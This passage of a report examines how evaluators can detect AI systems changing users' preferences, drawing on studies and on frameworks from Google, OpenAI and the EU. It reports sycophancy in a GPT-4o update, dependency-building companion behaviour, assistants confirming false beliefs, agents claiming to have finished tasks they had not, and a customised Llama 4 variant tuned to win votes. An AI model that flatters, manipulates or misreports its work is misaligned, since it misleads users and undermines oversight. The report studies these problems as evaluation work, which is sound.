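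Using initial preferences would protect Bob here, but if he had started as a conspiracy theorist, the system would try to keep him one and to convert him back if he changed his mind. Following initial preferences can also make someone unhappy. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to be a poet but would hate being one. A system that follows his initial ambition urges him to become a poet and then to stay one, however miserable he is.

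Unanimous improvement is the researchers' own proposal. It accepts a policy π only if every set of preferences the person could come to have rates it at least as highly as doing nothing:

$$\mathrm{EU}_\theta(\pi) \geq \mathrm{EU}_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every } \theta.$$

It then excludes any passing policy that another passing policy beats for some preferences and matches for the rest. It rules out evenings of nothing but series, because the woman's original preferences rate them at 4 and doing nothing at 6. But it can also rule out harmless changes. If some course of events could make her despise foreign languages, those possible preferences could rule out a language tutor she would enjoy now.

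The examples show that each standard can fail, but not how often. In them, we know everyone's preferences exactly, so better surveys wouldn't remove the disagreement. Carroll and colleagues point out that changing an example's story while keeping its numbers can make the same influence look good or bad, as replacing the series with a choir did above.

An evaluator has an easier task than a designer because she doesn't have to choose one standard for a system to maximise. She can report how well outcomes satisfy people's original preferences, their present ones, and those of a comparable control group. If all three scores rise, the choice of standard hardly matters. When the scores diverge, as in the evenings example, reporting only one would hide the disagreement.

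### Wanting more while liking less

Often nobody recorded what people wanted before they started using a system, but the gap between how much they want it now and how much they enjoy it can still provide evidence. The month-long companionship trial that Gausen described in her talk measured both.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments that enrolled 3,534 British adults. In the main experiment, 2,028 people signed up to talk with Llama 3.1 70B for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The other 1,506 had a single session and answered a follow-up survey a month later, with no AI sessions in between.

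The researchers varied how strongly the model sought a relationship with the user through behavior such as joking, claiming emotions or showing personal interest. They did this with a steering vector, a fixed pattern that they added to the model's internal activations or subtracted from them. Adding more made the model warmer, and subtracting it made the model more formal. This let them vary the strength of the behavior at random with little change to the model's other abilities.

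After each conversation, people rated how engaging the model was out of 100. In the first session, they rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points higher than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. Ratings of the relationship-seeking versions had fallen by about three points over the month, and ratings of the relationship-avoiding ones had risen by a similar amount.

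Wanting, by contrast, rose over the month. Each week, people rated their agreement with "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Agreement averaged 6 points higher for the relationship-seeking versions, and it increased for all versions but faster for those. People who had used the relationship-seeking versions also ended up about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, after adjusting for how inclined they were at the start. They did not find those versions more helpful, and their emotional and social health was no better.

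The rise in sadness came mostly in the final week, when people were about to lose access to the model, so it isn't good evidence of a steady build-up. Some may also have been sorry to lose a paid study, but payment was the same for every version, so it can't easily explain the differences between them. Among people who had only a single session, the model's relationship-seeking had no detectable effect on their interest in companionship a month later. This fits the idea that repeated use matters, but the researchers did not randomly assign people to one experiment or the other.

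Kirk and colleagues also classified individuals by how their wanting and liking changed. For 23 per cent, wanting rose while liking fell, which the researchers consider a sign of dependency forming. That share means little by itself, because wanting rose for 68 per cent of people and liking fell for 41 per cent, so about 28 per cent would show both if the two were unrelated. The comparison between randomly assigned groups is more informative. There was about one extra case of this pattern for every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, and one for every 11 when the relationship-seeking version was combined with emotional conversations.

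Comparing how much a person seeks something out with how much she enjoys it is useful because both measurements are taken at the same time, so an evaluator doesn't have to choose between her past and present preferences. If she has learned to love choral music, we would expect her to enjoy it more as she seeks it out more. If she seeks something out more but enjoys it less, the change looks doubtful even by her present preferences.

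A gap between wanting and liking can have innocent explanations, though. People want medicine they don't enjoy, and Kirk and colleagues note that in healthy relationships excitement fades while attachment deepens. They think their case is different because people also felt less understood over the month, and their health did not improve. An evaluator should therefore measure benefits as well as enjoyment. A small gap doesn't rule out manipulation either. The woman in the evenings example both wants and likes her series, so this test would miss the shift in her tastes.

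### Asking people afterwards

A more direct check is to ask people later whether they are glad of the change. Regret is fairly strong evidence of a problem, because the person objects even after being changed. Endorsement is weaker evidence that the change was harmless, because a thorough enough change in preferences would also make people approve of it. Suppose one version of the system partly changes what 100 people want and 20 regret it, while another completely changes what 100 people want and 5 regret it. The second version has the lower regret rate but may have done more harm.

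*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with an AI assistant, found that some people had sent messages drafted by the assistant to partners or others close to them, and later regretted it because the words didn't feel like their own. Others had acted on false beliefs they adopted with the assistant's encouragement, for example by ending relationships or moving house, and most of these people still held the beliefs. The study found no confirmed cases of distorted value judgments, and it could detect regret only when people expressed it to the assistant.

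An evaluator can also tell people how the system influenced them and what its training rewarded, then ask whether they would have agreed to this in advance. This can reveal objections that people wouldn't report if asked only about regret. Someone may be glad she joined a choir but object that the assistant got her there by hiding her friends' invitations.

The answer still comes from someone the system may have changed, so the evaluator should give the same description to a randomly chosen group that hasn't used it. If 70 per cent of users consent and only 30 per cent of non-users do, using the system has made people more willing to accept its influence. It may have changed their values, or they may have learned something about its benefits that newcomers can't know. Either way, the evaluator shouldn't treat the users' 70 per cent as independent approval.

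Researchers can also measure people again after a break. If their preferences drift back, as opinions mostly did in Hackenburg's follow-up, the change probably depended on continued contact. If they don't, the influence may still have been unfair, since unfair influence can last too. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the people who used the model for a month answered the final questions on their last day, so the results don't show whether their wanting faded afterwards. Measuring outcomes that depend less on taste, such as sleep, savings or time spent with other people, also helps.

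A break can also hide influence that mattered at the time. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), 200 American adults reasoned about a decision with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, or with a non-interactive AI control. Those who talked with a chatbot gave more priority to personal concerns, but the shift had receded by the next task. A survey a week later would probably have missed the shift, even if someone had resigned from a job while it lasted. Evaluators need to measure preferences when people decide as well as after the break.

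### When the original preferences were never firm

These comparisons with "original preferences" assume that people had some and that the evaluator recorded them correctly. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that these assumptions often fail for the ratings used in RLHF. People sometimes have no opinion but answer anyway to be cooperative, or form a preference on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind. They also sometimes interpret a term such as "helpful" differently from one another. A firm preference should stay the same when the question is repeated later or reworded, or when the options are reordered.

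They tested consistency in two datasets of human ratings. Excluding the least consistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6 per cent of prompts, and shifted average ratings by 13.2 points out of 100. So the inconsistency didn't average out as random noise would.

An experiment suggests that asking people to explain their preferences won't solve this. It tested choice blindness, people's failure to notice that somebody has switched their choice. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people chose the better of two AI responses and then justified the choice. On a fifth of trials, when asked for the justification, they were shown the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They failed to report 91 per cent of the 200 swaps. One participant rejected a factually wrong answer, then praised it as specific and accurate.

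These were brief judgments of unfamiliar text, and the second page did not show the two responses side by side, so the result doesn't mean people would overlook a change in their deepest values. But earlier experiments that Wu cites found that people immediately noticed only a third to a half of such reversals in their moral attitudes. In other experiments, false feedback about people's earlier choices changed their later choices between faces and even how they intended to vote, so a survey can change the preferences it is supposed to record.

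Some evidence suggests that people's preferences are more stable. *PRISM-X* (2026) showed 530 people the instructions they had written for an ideal AI about 22 months earlier, and 488 agreed that these still represented their preferences. However, people in Wu's experiment readily defended answers they had never given, so agreeing with an old answer may be weak evidence of what someone would write from scratch. Evaluators should ask the question again before showing people their previous answers.

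A control group accounts for people whose answers would have changed anyway, but it can't provide a stable baseline for someone who never had stable preferences. If the woman in the evenings example would have rated friends and series at 6 each in a survey on another day, then evenings spent only on series score 6 by her "original" preferences, and the apparent loss disappears.

Evaluators can find such people by asking them the same question twice, some days apart and in different words, before they use the system. Those whose answers conflict belong in a separate group. They may be especially easy to influence, because the system can help form a preference they didn't yet have, but a shift away from their first answer doesn't show that the system overrode what they wanted.

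## Reading ratings and usage records after release

The trials described so far depend on researchers who recruit people, assign them to groups or establish the right answers in advance. After releasing a system, a developer has records of far more conversations than any trial provides, but it seldom knows which answers were right or what users would have done without them. It has to work from ratings, votes and records of what people did next. In April 2025, OpenAI relied on such reactions to approve an update to ChatGPT, then withdrew it within days.

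### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. The next day, it started restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

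Most of the evidence before the launch had been favourable. The new version generally did well on OpenAI's test sets. Users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives a new version to some users and compares their reactions with everyone else's. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed that risk before but had no test for it in the release process. It gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' unease, launched the new version, and later called this the wrong decision.

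An A/B test is a randomised trial, so OpenAI had a control group. The test could show that the update made people like the model more, but not why, because flattery and better answers both raise approval. Adding more users would not have separated the two causes, but measuring a different outcome might have, such as whether people still thought a week later that the advice had been good.

The update also added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which brought training closer to what the test measured. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. If a developer trains a model on ratings and then uses similar ratings to decide whether to release it, the test is not an independent check, because a model that has learned to please raters will probably please them again. OpenAI gave no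 figures for the separate changes, so outsiders can't tell how much the thumbs ratings contributed.

OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy to its release process and planned an optional early-testing phase for users. It also committed to block a launch over problems such as deception or personality, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions and the A/B results look good. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first and shorter explanation, OpenAI had promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction should be harder to win with flattery than an immediate thumbs-up, but it can still rise because the system has changed what people want.

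### Separating style from substance in public votes

Outsiders can't see ChatGPT's ratings, but they can see public rankings. On Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, users see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. Arena reports more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes.

The ranking comes from the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength, β, and chooses the strengths that best fit the votes. The bigger the difference between two strengths, the more often the stronger model should win. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), by the research group that started the site, added a term for presentation:

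$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_A-\beta_B+\gamma z)}}.$$

z measures how much longer A's answer is than B's, and γ is the effect of length on the vote. To compute z, LMSYS divided the difference in length by the total length of the two answers, then rescaled the result. A gap of 20 tokens therefore makes z much larger when the answers are 20 and 40 tokens long than when they are 500 and 520. LMSYS added similar terms for headings, bold text and lists. Because the regression estimates these effects together with the models' strengths, each β describes how a model would do against an opponent whose answers had the same length and formatting.

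Answer length mattered most, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, so much of the apparent appeal of lists came from the length of the answers that contained them.

An effect of this size can reverse a close ranking. If model A is slightly weaker than model B, with a β that is 0.12 lower, A would win 47 per cent of the votes when their answers look alike. If A's answers are longer by one unit of z, and γ is about 0.25, the exponent becomes −0.12 + 0.25 = 0.13 and A wins 53 per cent. A ranking based on votes alone would then put A first, even though style control puts it second.

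The real ranking was just as sensitive. Five models shared sixth place before the adjustment. Afterwards, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to 4th and Llama 3.1 405B stayed 6th, while an experimental Gemini 1.5 Flash fell to 9th, GPT-4o mini to 11th and Grok-2 mini to 18th.

Style control can also hide part of a real improvement, because it holds length fixed. LMSYS points out that when a model explains its reasoning step by step, the answer may become both longer and better.

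### The Llama 4 version that people voted for

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and promoted its second place on the Arena ranking. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that Meta had earned this place with an "experimental chat version", not the version it released. Arena's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was customised for human preference. They published over 2,000 of its contests, in which it gave long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules did not specifically forbid customised versions.

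Style control lowered the customised version from second place to fifth. When Arena tested the released version, it came 32nd. The difference between fifth and 32nd doesn't measure charm, because the two versions may also have differed in substance, and models' scores were often so close that a small difference could move a model many places. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks the released version 15th of the 101 models it tracked at the time on a capability index that combines benchmark results. The two lists cover different models, so the ranks aren't directly comparable, but the index does suggest that Arena votes alone are a poor guide to the released model's ability.

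The site formerly called LMArena now lists only publicly available models. If a company tested a model there before releasing it, the score stays marked as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Companies may still test several unreleased variants anonymously. If one tests ten equally good variants, and each score has a standard error of about 10 points, the highest score will be about 15 points too high on average, by luck. New votes after release correct for that luck, but not for the company having picked the variant that voters found most pleasing. That kind of selection made Krueger's simulated recommenders change their readers more.

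### What style control misses

Style control adjusts only for the features that someone has chosen to measure. In a later analysis, Arena added emoji and tone, using a language model to sort answers into five tones from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64 per cent of the time and negative ones 78 per cent. After Arena adjusted for emoji and tone as well, the customised Llama 4 and Grok-3 dropped in the ranking and Claude 3.7, whose style was plainer, rose. Cheerful answers may also be better, so adjusting for tone, like adjusting for length, may remove some real differences in quality.

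Anything else that wins votes stays in β, which readers of the ranking interpret as quality. For example, two answers about a business plan might match in length, layout and tone, but one praises the plan and the other points out that the owner has forgotten to budget for rent. If the owner votes for the praise, the regression gives the flattering model a higher strength. The same happens when a voter prefers a confident wrong answer to a correct one with caveats. Voters choose their own questions and often can't check the answers, and the votes don't record which answer was correct.

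Users may also vote for what is familiar. In March 2026, Arena began turning a tenth of its ordinary chats into contests between models partway through. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier replies. Users may have grown used to that company's style, or its models may continue each other's work more smoothly. Arena now adjusts for this advantage, but could do so only after noticing it.

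### Disempowerment in real conversations

A vote on one answer is weak evidence of how a long series of conversations affects someone's life. *Who's in Charge?*, the Anthropic-led study that found people regretting messages the assistant had drafted, examined about 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. It looked for three ways a conversation could disempower someone. The assistant might distort their beliefs about reality, make moral judgments for them, or take over actions that ought to express their values.

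The researchers measured the potential for disempowerment rather than disempowerment itself, because they could rarely tell a person's values from a transcript. Claude Haiku 4.5 first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the potential in the rest from none to severe. For beliefs, the potential is mild if the AI lets a minor factual error pass, and severe if it confirms a delusion or invents information. For actions, it is mild if the user asks "should I send this now?" and severe if the user hands over many decisions in different areas of life. Opus also looked for signs that the potential had been realised, such as a user saying she had sent the message and regretted it.

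| What the assistant may distort | Severe potential | Signs that it happened | Ratings where there was potential | Ratings where it seems to have happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgments | 1 in 2,100 | None found | Above average | Below average |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 | Above average | Below average |

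The ratings come from a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and they cover moderate as well as severe cases. This sample contained apparent cases of distorted value judgments, although the researchers found none in the main sample.

An average across all conversations could hide a serious change in personal advice, because rates differ widely between topics. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for disempowerment, compared with under 1 per cent of those on software development, which accounted for around 40 per cent of use.

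People who had apparently come to believe something false still rated their conversations well, so ratings would not have exposed the problem. People who had acted against their values gave lower ratings, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because the researchers often identified such cases by the user's expressions of regret. Someone who has just told the assistant she regrets following its advice is unlikely to rate the conversation well.

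The researchers also tested whether a reward model would favour such conversations. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering replies, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 replies to each, and picked replies with a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Picking from more replies barely changed the share of disempowering ones among those picked. Users' approval therefore need not push training in a harmful direction if the reward includes other things, but this reward did little to discourage disempowering replies.

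All these rates depend on an automatic judge. Over 95 per cent of its ratings fell within one level of a human's, but even a few false flags can distort a low rate, as with the cue counts in the Google DeepMind trials. The judge found severe potential for distorted beliefs in 0.076 per cent of the 1.5 million conversations, or about 1,140. If it wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 2,000, about 750 of those flags would be false. The screening step also missed around a tenth of the relevant conversations. The researchers therefore warn against treating the rates as precise.

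In the sample of rated conversations, moderate and severe disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. This could reflect a change in which conversations people rate rather than worse behaviour by Claude. If 1,000 rated conversations include 400 complaints about simple failures and 100 other conversations that are potentially disempowering, the potentially disempowering share is 10 per cent. If a better model reduces the complaints to 100, only 700 rated conversations remain and the share rises to 14 per cent, though the number of potentially disempowering conversations is the same. The researchers list this among several explanations and don't choose between them.

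These figures are not rates of manipulation either. Anthropic stresses that users mostly asked for what they got, with questions such as "what should I do?", and rarely objected to the answer. Someone who has an assistant write to her sister may just want help with writing, but we can't tell from the transcripts whether she would have asked for so much help without months of agreeable replies.

### Checking, reversals and later outcomes

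Developers can look for signs of influence in what people do as well as in how they rate a system. Each sign below also has an innocent explanation.

| Sign | Why it might be worrying | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| People check answers less | They trust the system more than it deserves | The system is more reliable |
| People keep relying on it after an error | Errors no longer affect their trust | One error means little after a long good record |
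| People reverse fewer decisions | They no longer notice mistakes | There are fewer mistakes |
| Ratings are high but later outcomes are poor | The system pleases people without helping them | Bad luck, or harder problems |

Checking is the hardest of these to interpret, because people ought to check a more reliable system less. Suppose a check takes two minutes and a missed error wastes half an hour. If one answer in ten is wrong, checking saves an average of three minutes per answer, which is more than the two minutes it takes. If one in 25 is wrong, it saves only 1.2 minutes and isn't worth doing. A sensible user would therefore stop checking routine answers from the better system, and her usage record would look the same as if a persuasive but unreliable system had persuaded her to trust it.

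To tell these apart, a developer needs to know how often the system is wrong. The developer can have experts work out the right answers for a random sample of real conversations, then count the errors that users didn't check. In the invented example below, users check right and wrong answers equally often.

| Version | Answers that are wrong | Answers that users check | Unchecked errors per 1,000 answers |
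|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 10% | 60% | 40 |
| New version, more reliable | 4% | 30% | 28 |
| New version, only more trusted | 10% | 30% | 70 |

Users check half as often with both new versions, but the number of unchecked errors falls in one and rises in the other. Better accuracy doesn't guarantee fewer unchecked errors. If the more reliable version were wrong 6 per cent of the time, users would leave 42 unchecked, slightly more than before. Usage records also miss some checks, since a developer can see a user click on a source but not phone a friend.

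A developer can sometimes get the right answers to past questions without extra work, because an error has since come to light. If it discovers that its assistant has spent a month giving the wrong dose for a medicine, it can check how many users questioned the answer at the time and compare that with how many questioned a similar error by an earlier version.

To measure how much people rely on an assistant after it makes errors, analysts need to count those who stopped using it. Suppose 100 people who follow the assistant's advice 90 per cent of the time each discover a serious mistake, and 30 of them stop using it. If the other 70 carry on as before, the recorded rate stays at 90 per cent, but it falls to 63 per cent if those who left are counted as following none of the advice. Continued trust among those who stay can be reasonable. A fifth error in 201 answers barely changes the assistant's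 track record, whereas a first error in ten answers should make anyone more careful.

Reversals include undoing an edit, returning a purchase or telling the assistant that it got something wrong. In June 2026, Arena began ranking AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, partly by records of this kind, such as retries, expressions of disapproval and how well a model responds to correction. In September, it had to redefine its score for responding to correction. The old score measured only whether a model fixed a mistake after a user pointed it out, so a model that made no mistakes got no credit. A model that made 20 mistakes and fixed 16 (80 per cent) would beat one that made five and fixed three (60 per cent), though the second left fewer mistakes unfixed and took up less of the user's time. The new score covers every reply that Arena can judge.

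That change helps with competence, but corrections still depend on users noticing mistakes. In October 2026, Arena added an index of agents' failures in real use, including unauthorised actions and deceptive claims to have completed a task. Such an index can record misconduct that users missed, if the person or system judging the records can recognise it. It doesn't measure how many users believed the false claims.

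Comparing immediate ratings with later outcomes would have been the most useful of these checks for the GPT-4o update. A developer could keep a random group of users on the old version for a month and follow up a random sample from each group. Suppose 80 per cent of the old version's users approve of its advice at first, and 70 per cent say a month later that it worked. If the figures for the new version are 90 and 65 per cent, it is probably more pleasing but no more useful, because luck and the difficulty of users' problems should affect both groups about equally.

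The follow-up can still fail if dissatisfied users don't reply, or if the system has convinced people that bad advice was good, as apparently happened with Claude users who adopted false beliefs. The developer should therefore use outcomes that don't depend on the user's opinion where possible, such as whether a program still runs or a tax return was accepted.

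## Combining the measures into a judgement

An evaluator who runs several of these tests on a new version will often get results that seem to conflict, because one upgrade can make a model both more accurate and more misleading, and a small test can miss a real change. The table below lists the main patterns, what each suggests, and what the evaluator should rule out before accepting that explanation. The false approval rate in the table covers only questions that both versions got wrong.

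| Result | What it suggests | What to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness up, false approval flat | Greater competence | Too few wrong answers to detect a rise |
| Approval and false approval up, correctness flat | Misleading influence | New errors that happen to be harder to find |
| Persuasion up equally for truths and falsehoods | Greater persuasive power in general | An old version that more often declined to argue for falsehoods |
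| Manipulative tactics up only where influence pays | Influence used as a means | Instructions that changed more than the payoff |
| Correctness and false approval both up | Greater competence, with more convincing errors | New errors that happen to be harder to find |
| Persuasion up a lot for truths and a little for falsehoods | Mostly better explanations, with some general persuasive power | Different questions, or people with different confidence |

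The last two patterns, in which capability and influence grow together, are probably common, because knowledge and fluent writing help with both. In the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, false approval rose by 18 points while correctness barely changed. That is a much purer case of misleading influence than most upgrades will be.

Several rows can apply to the same model. For example, false approval depends on how the model answers ordinary questions, while a persuasion trial measures what it can do when told to argue for a falsehood, which it might never do without that instruction.

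### One upgrade, test by test

Suppose a company has a new version of an assistant that answers personal finance questions, such as whether repaying a loan early would save money. Accountants have prepared an answer key. The company runs its tests in the order below.

| Test | Old version | New version | Verdict so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | 75% | 82% | None |
| Correct answers | 70% | 80% | More competent |
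| False approval, 100 wrong answers each | 40% | 44% | More competent, apparently no more misleading |
| Tactics where influence pays / does not pay | 5% / 4% | 6% / 5% | No sign that influence is a means |
| Movement toward true / false claims | 10 / 4 points | 14 / 8 points | More persuasive whatever the truth |
| False approval, 385 wrong answers each | 40% | 50% | More competent, with more convincing errors |

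The new version looks like a straightforward improvement on four tests, but not in the persuasion trial, where its persuasiveness rose as much when it argued for falsehoods as when it argued for truths. Perhaps it can mislead people when told to but doesn't in its ordinary answers, or perhaps the first test of false approval was too small.

That test found a rise of four points, but its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a fall of about 10 points to a rise of about 18. A four-point rise is about 1.2 times as likely if false approval hasn't changed as if it has risen by ten points, so the result hardly helps to decide between the two. The company therefore repeats the test with 385 wrong answers from each version and finds a ten-point rise. That result is about 50 times as likely if there is a real ten-point rise as if there is no change.

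The new version's errors are more convincing, but there are fewer of them. Suppose, for simplicity, that reviewers approve 90 per cent of correct answers from either version, and that the false approval rates apply to all wrong answers. Out of 1,000 answers, the reviewers approve 120 wrong ones from the old version (40 per cent of 300) and 100 from the new one (50 per cent of 200). The share of approved answers that are wrong falls from 16 per cent to 12 per cent. The new version's false approval rate would have to reach 60 per cent for reviewers to approve as many wrong answers as they did from the old one.

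So users who follow approved advice are better off with the new version, while the reviewers have become a weaker check on it. The verdict would change again if the payoff experiment had shown tactics rising to 16 per cent where influence is rewarded and 5 per cent where it isn't. The difference in differences would then be ten points instead of zero, and the company would need to fix the reward. Better reviewers would catch some of the errors, but the reward would still encourage the model to produce them.

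### How many wrong answers a test needs

The number 385 comes from the usual formula for comparing two shares. If false approval is $f_1$ for the old version and $f_2$ for the new one, the number of wrong answers needed from each is about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[f_1(1-f_1) + f_2(1-f_2)]}{(f_2 - f_1)^2}.$$

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5 per cent significance level, and the 0.84 to an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For a rise from 40 to 50 per cent, n is 7.85 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 385.

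Only wrong answers count towards this total. If 20 per cent of a model's outputs are wrong, the evaluator needs about 1,900 outputs to find 385 wrong ones. At 10 per cent the number is 3,850, and at 2 per cent it is over 19,000. The evaluator therefore needs more outputs as models improve, and more still if the test only includes questions that both versions got wrong. If the new version gets 20 per cent of questions wrong and the old version got a quarter of those right, only 15 per cent of questions qualify, and the evaluator needs about 2,570 outputs.

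Producing the outputs takes little work, and so does checking them if the answer key is automatic. Human judgement takes most of the time. At ten minutes per output, the time Wen's programming judges had, reviewing 1,925 outputs takes about 320 hours for each model. An evaluator could instead show judges 385 wrong outputs mixed with 385 right ones, which takes about 128 hours. But judges who notice that half the outputs are wrong may become more suspicious than a real reviewer would be, which would lower false approval for both versions. Harder questions also produce more errors per hour, but the result then applies only to hard questions.

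These numbers are right only if every verdict is independent, and verdicts from the same person aren't. A lenient judge approves most wrong answers, so after her first ten verdicts, the next thirty mostly confirm that she is lenient and add much less about how other reviewers would react. As with the panel of experts who shared the same folk wisdom, we have to divide the number of verdicts by $1 + (n-1)\rho$, where n is now the number of verdicts each judge gives and ρ is the correlation between verdicts from the same judge. If ρ is 0.1, 385 verdicts from ten judges, about 38 each, are equivalent to only about 81 independent verdicts, while 385 verdicts from 77 judges, five each, are equivalent to 275. Having each judge review both versions on different questions also helps, because her leniency then raises both rates and largely cancels out of the comparison.

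### What the current rules measure

Companies and regulators have to decide with less evidence than this. Some of their rules concern a model's ability to manipulate, some its tendency to do so, and others the harm that results.

Google's rule is based on a model's ability to manipulate people. Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025 as a "critical capability level", a level of ability at which a model could pose a severe risk without extra safeguards. The current version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), sets this level at the ability to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts", where this could reasonably be expected to add to harm on a severe scale. Added harm is measured against a world without generative AI, and the concern is that somebody will misuse the model. For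 weapons, the framework also has a lower level for significant but less than severe harm. It has no such level for manipulation. Google calls the manipulation level exploratory and expects that it may change substantially.

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) shows how the company applies the rule. Gemini 3 Pro showed a stronger tendency to manipulate than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, using manipulative cues more often both when instructed to manipulate and when asked only to help a user decide. In a trial with British participants, both models changed beliefs and behaviour more than flashcards did on most measures, but did not differ significantly from each other. Google concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the level, relying mainly on this trial because the rule concerns what someone misusing the model could achieve.

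This is reasonable by the rule's standard, since the results were not close to the "alert threshold" that Google sets as an early warning. The trial is much weaker as a comparison of two versions. Of its 610 participants, 421 talked to a model. If half of these talked to each version, the trial had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 14 percentage points in the share who changed their minds, so it could easily have missed a smaller gain.

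Article 5 of the EU's AI Act covers harm only when it comes about in a particular way. *Prohibited practices*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists conditions that must all hold. Someone must market or use an AI system that deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The techniques must have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, and they must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The text on artificialintelligenceact.eu adds that people must take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.

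Proving a breach therefore takes several of the measurements described earlier. Counting tactics helps show whether the system used manipulative techniques, and a trial with a control group helps show whether people would have decided otherwise. Neither establishes significant harm. The payoff experiment is less important here because, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out, the ban applies even without an intention to manipulate. The invented finance assistant would probably not break this rule. Its errors are more convincing, but there is no sign that it uses manipulative techniques to make them so, and most wrong answers about a loan cost too little to count as significant harm.

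Developers can voluntarily follow the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the Act. According to Akbulut and colleagues, the Code also defines harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes. While officials were drafting it, there was controversy over how much testing it should require. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, report that some members of the European Parliament objected when a draft made it optional to test whether models could spread disinformation and undermine democracy.

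OpenAI used to grade its models on their ability to persuade. Its first framework tracked four risks: persuasion, cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy. It graded each from low to critical. As Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a model reached the critical grade for persuasion if its content could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their interests.

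In April 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped persuasion from the risks it tracks. The company now tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe and new, and if its harm is either immediate or impossible to remedy. Severe means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI concluded that persuasion did not meet these criteria, but did not explain which ones it failed, and argued that many of its dangers need society-wide solutions. It said it would instead address persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

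Critics thought this was a mistake. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that fights AI-manipulated media, told Goldman and Kahn that models were becoming more persuasive just as OpenAI downgraded the risk. Mowshowitz accepts that society has to respond but doesn't think this excuses the company from measuring the danger. But a safety researcher from outside OpenAI told Goldman and Kahn that the change seemed reasonable, partly because persuasion is hard to evaluate before release. That reason is only half right, because trials before release can measure how far a model moves people, as Google's did, but can't show whether thousands of small changes would swing an election.

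Harmful manipulation has since returned as a risk in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with the EU Code and a California law. The framework defines the risk by the damage it could do, such as election interference. It sets graded tiers for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control but none for manipulation, so no test result would automatically mean that the risk is too high. OpenAI thinks it can often handle manipulation better by monitoring use after release than by testing models beforehand.

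xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) assesses harmful manipulation as a "dual-use" capability, alongside weapons and cybersecurity. It covers malicious use and loss of control separately, as matters of behaviour.

Outside researchers have paid more attention to tendency. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, measures how often models attempt persuasion on harmful topics, as Kowal and colleagues did. In August 2025, four leading models attempted it almost every time on controversial and conspiratorial topics, and less often on plainly harmful ones. Newer GPT and Claude models did better, while Gemini did worse. These results matter to a company choosing safeguards, but under Google's current rule a model could become far more likely to attempt manipulation without moving any closer to the critical level.

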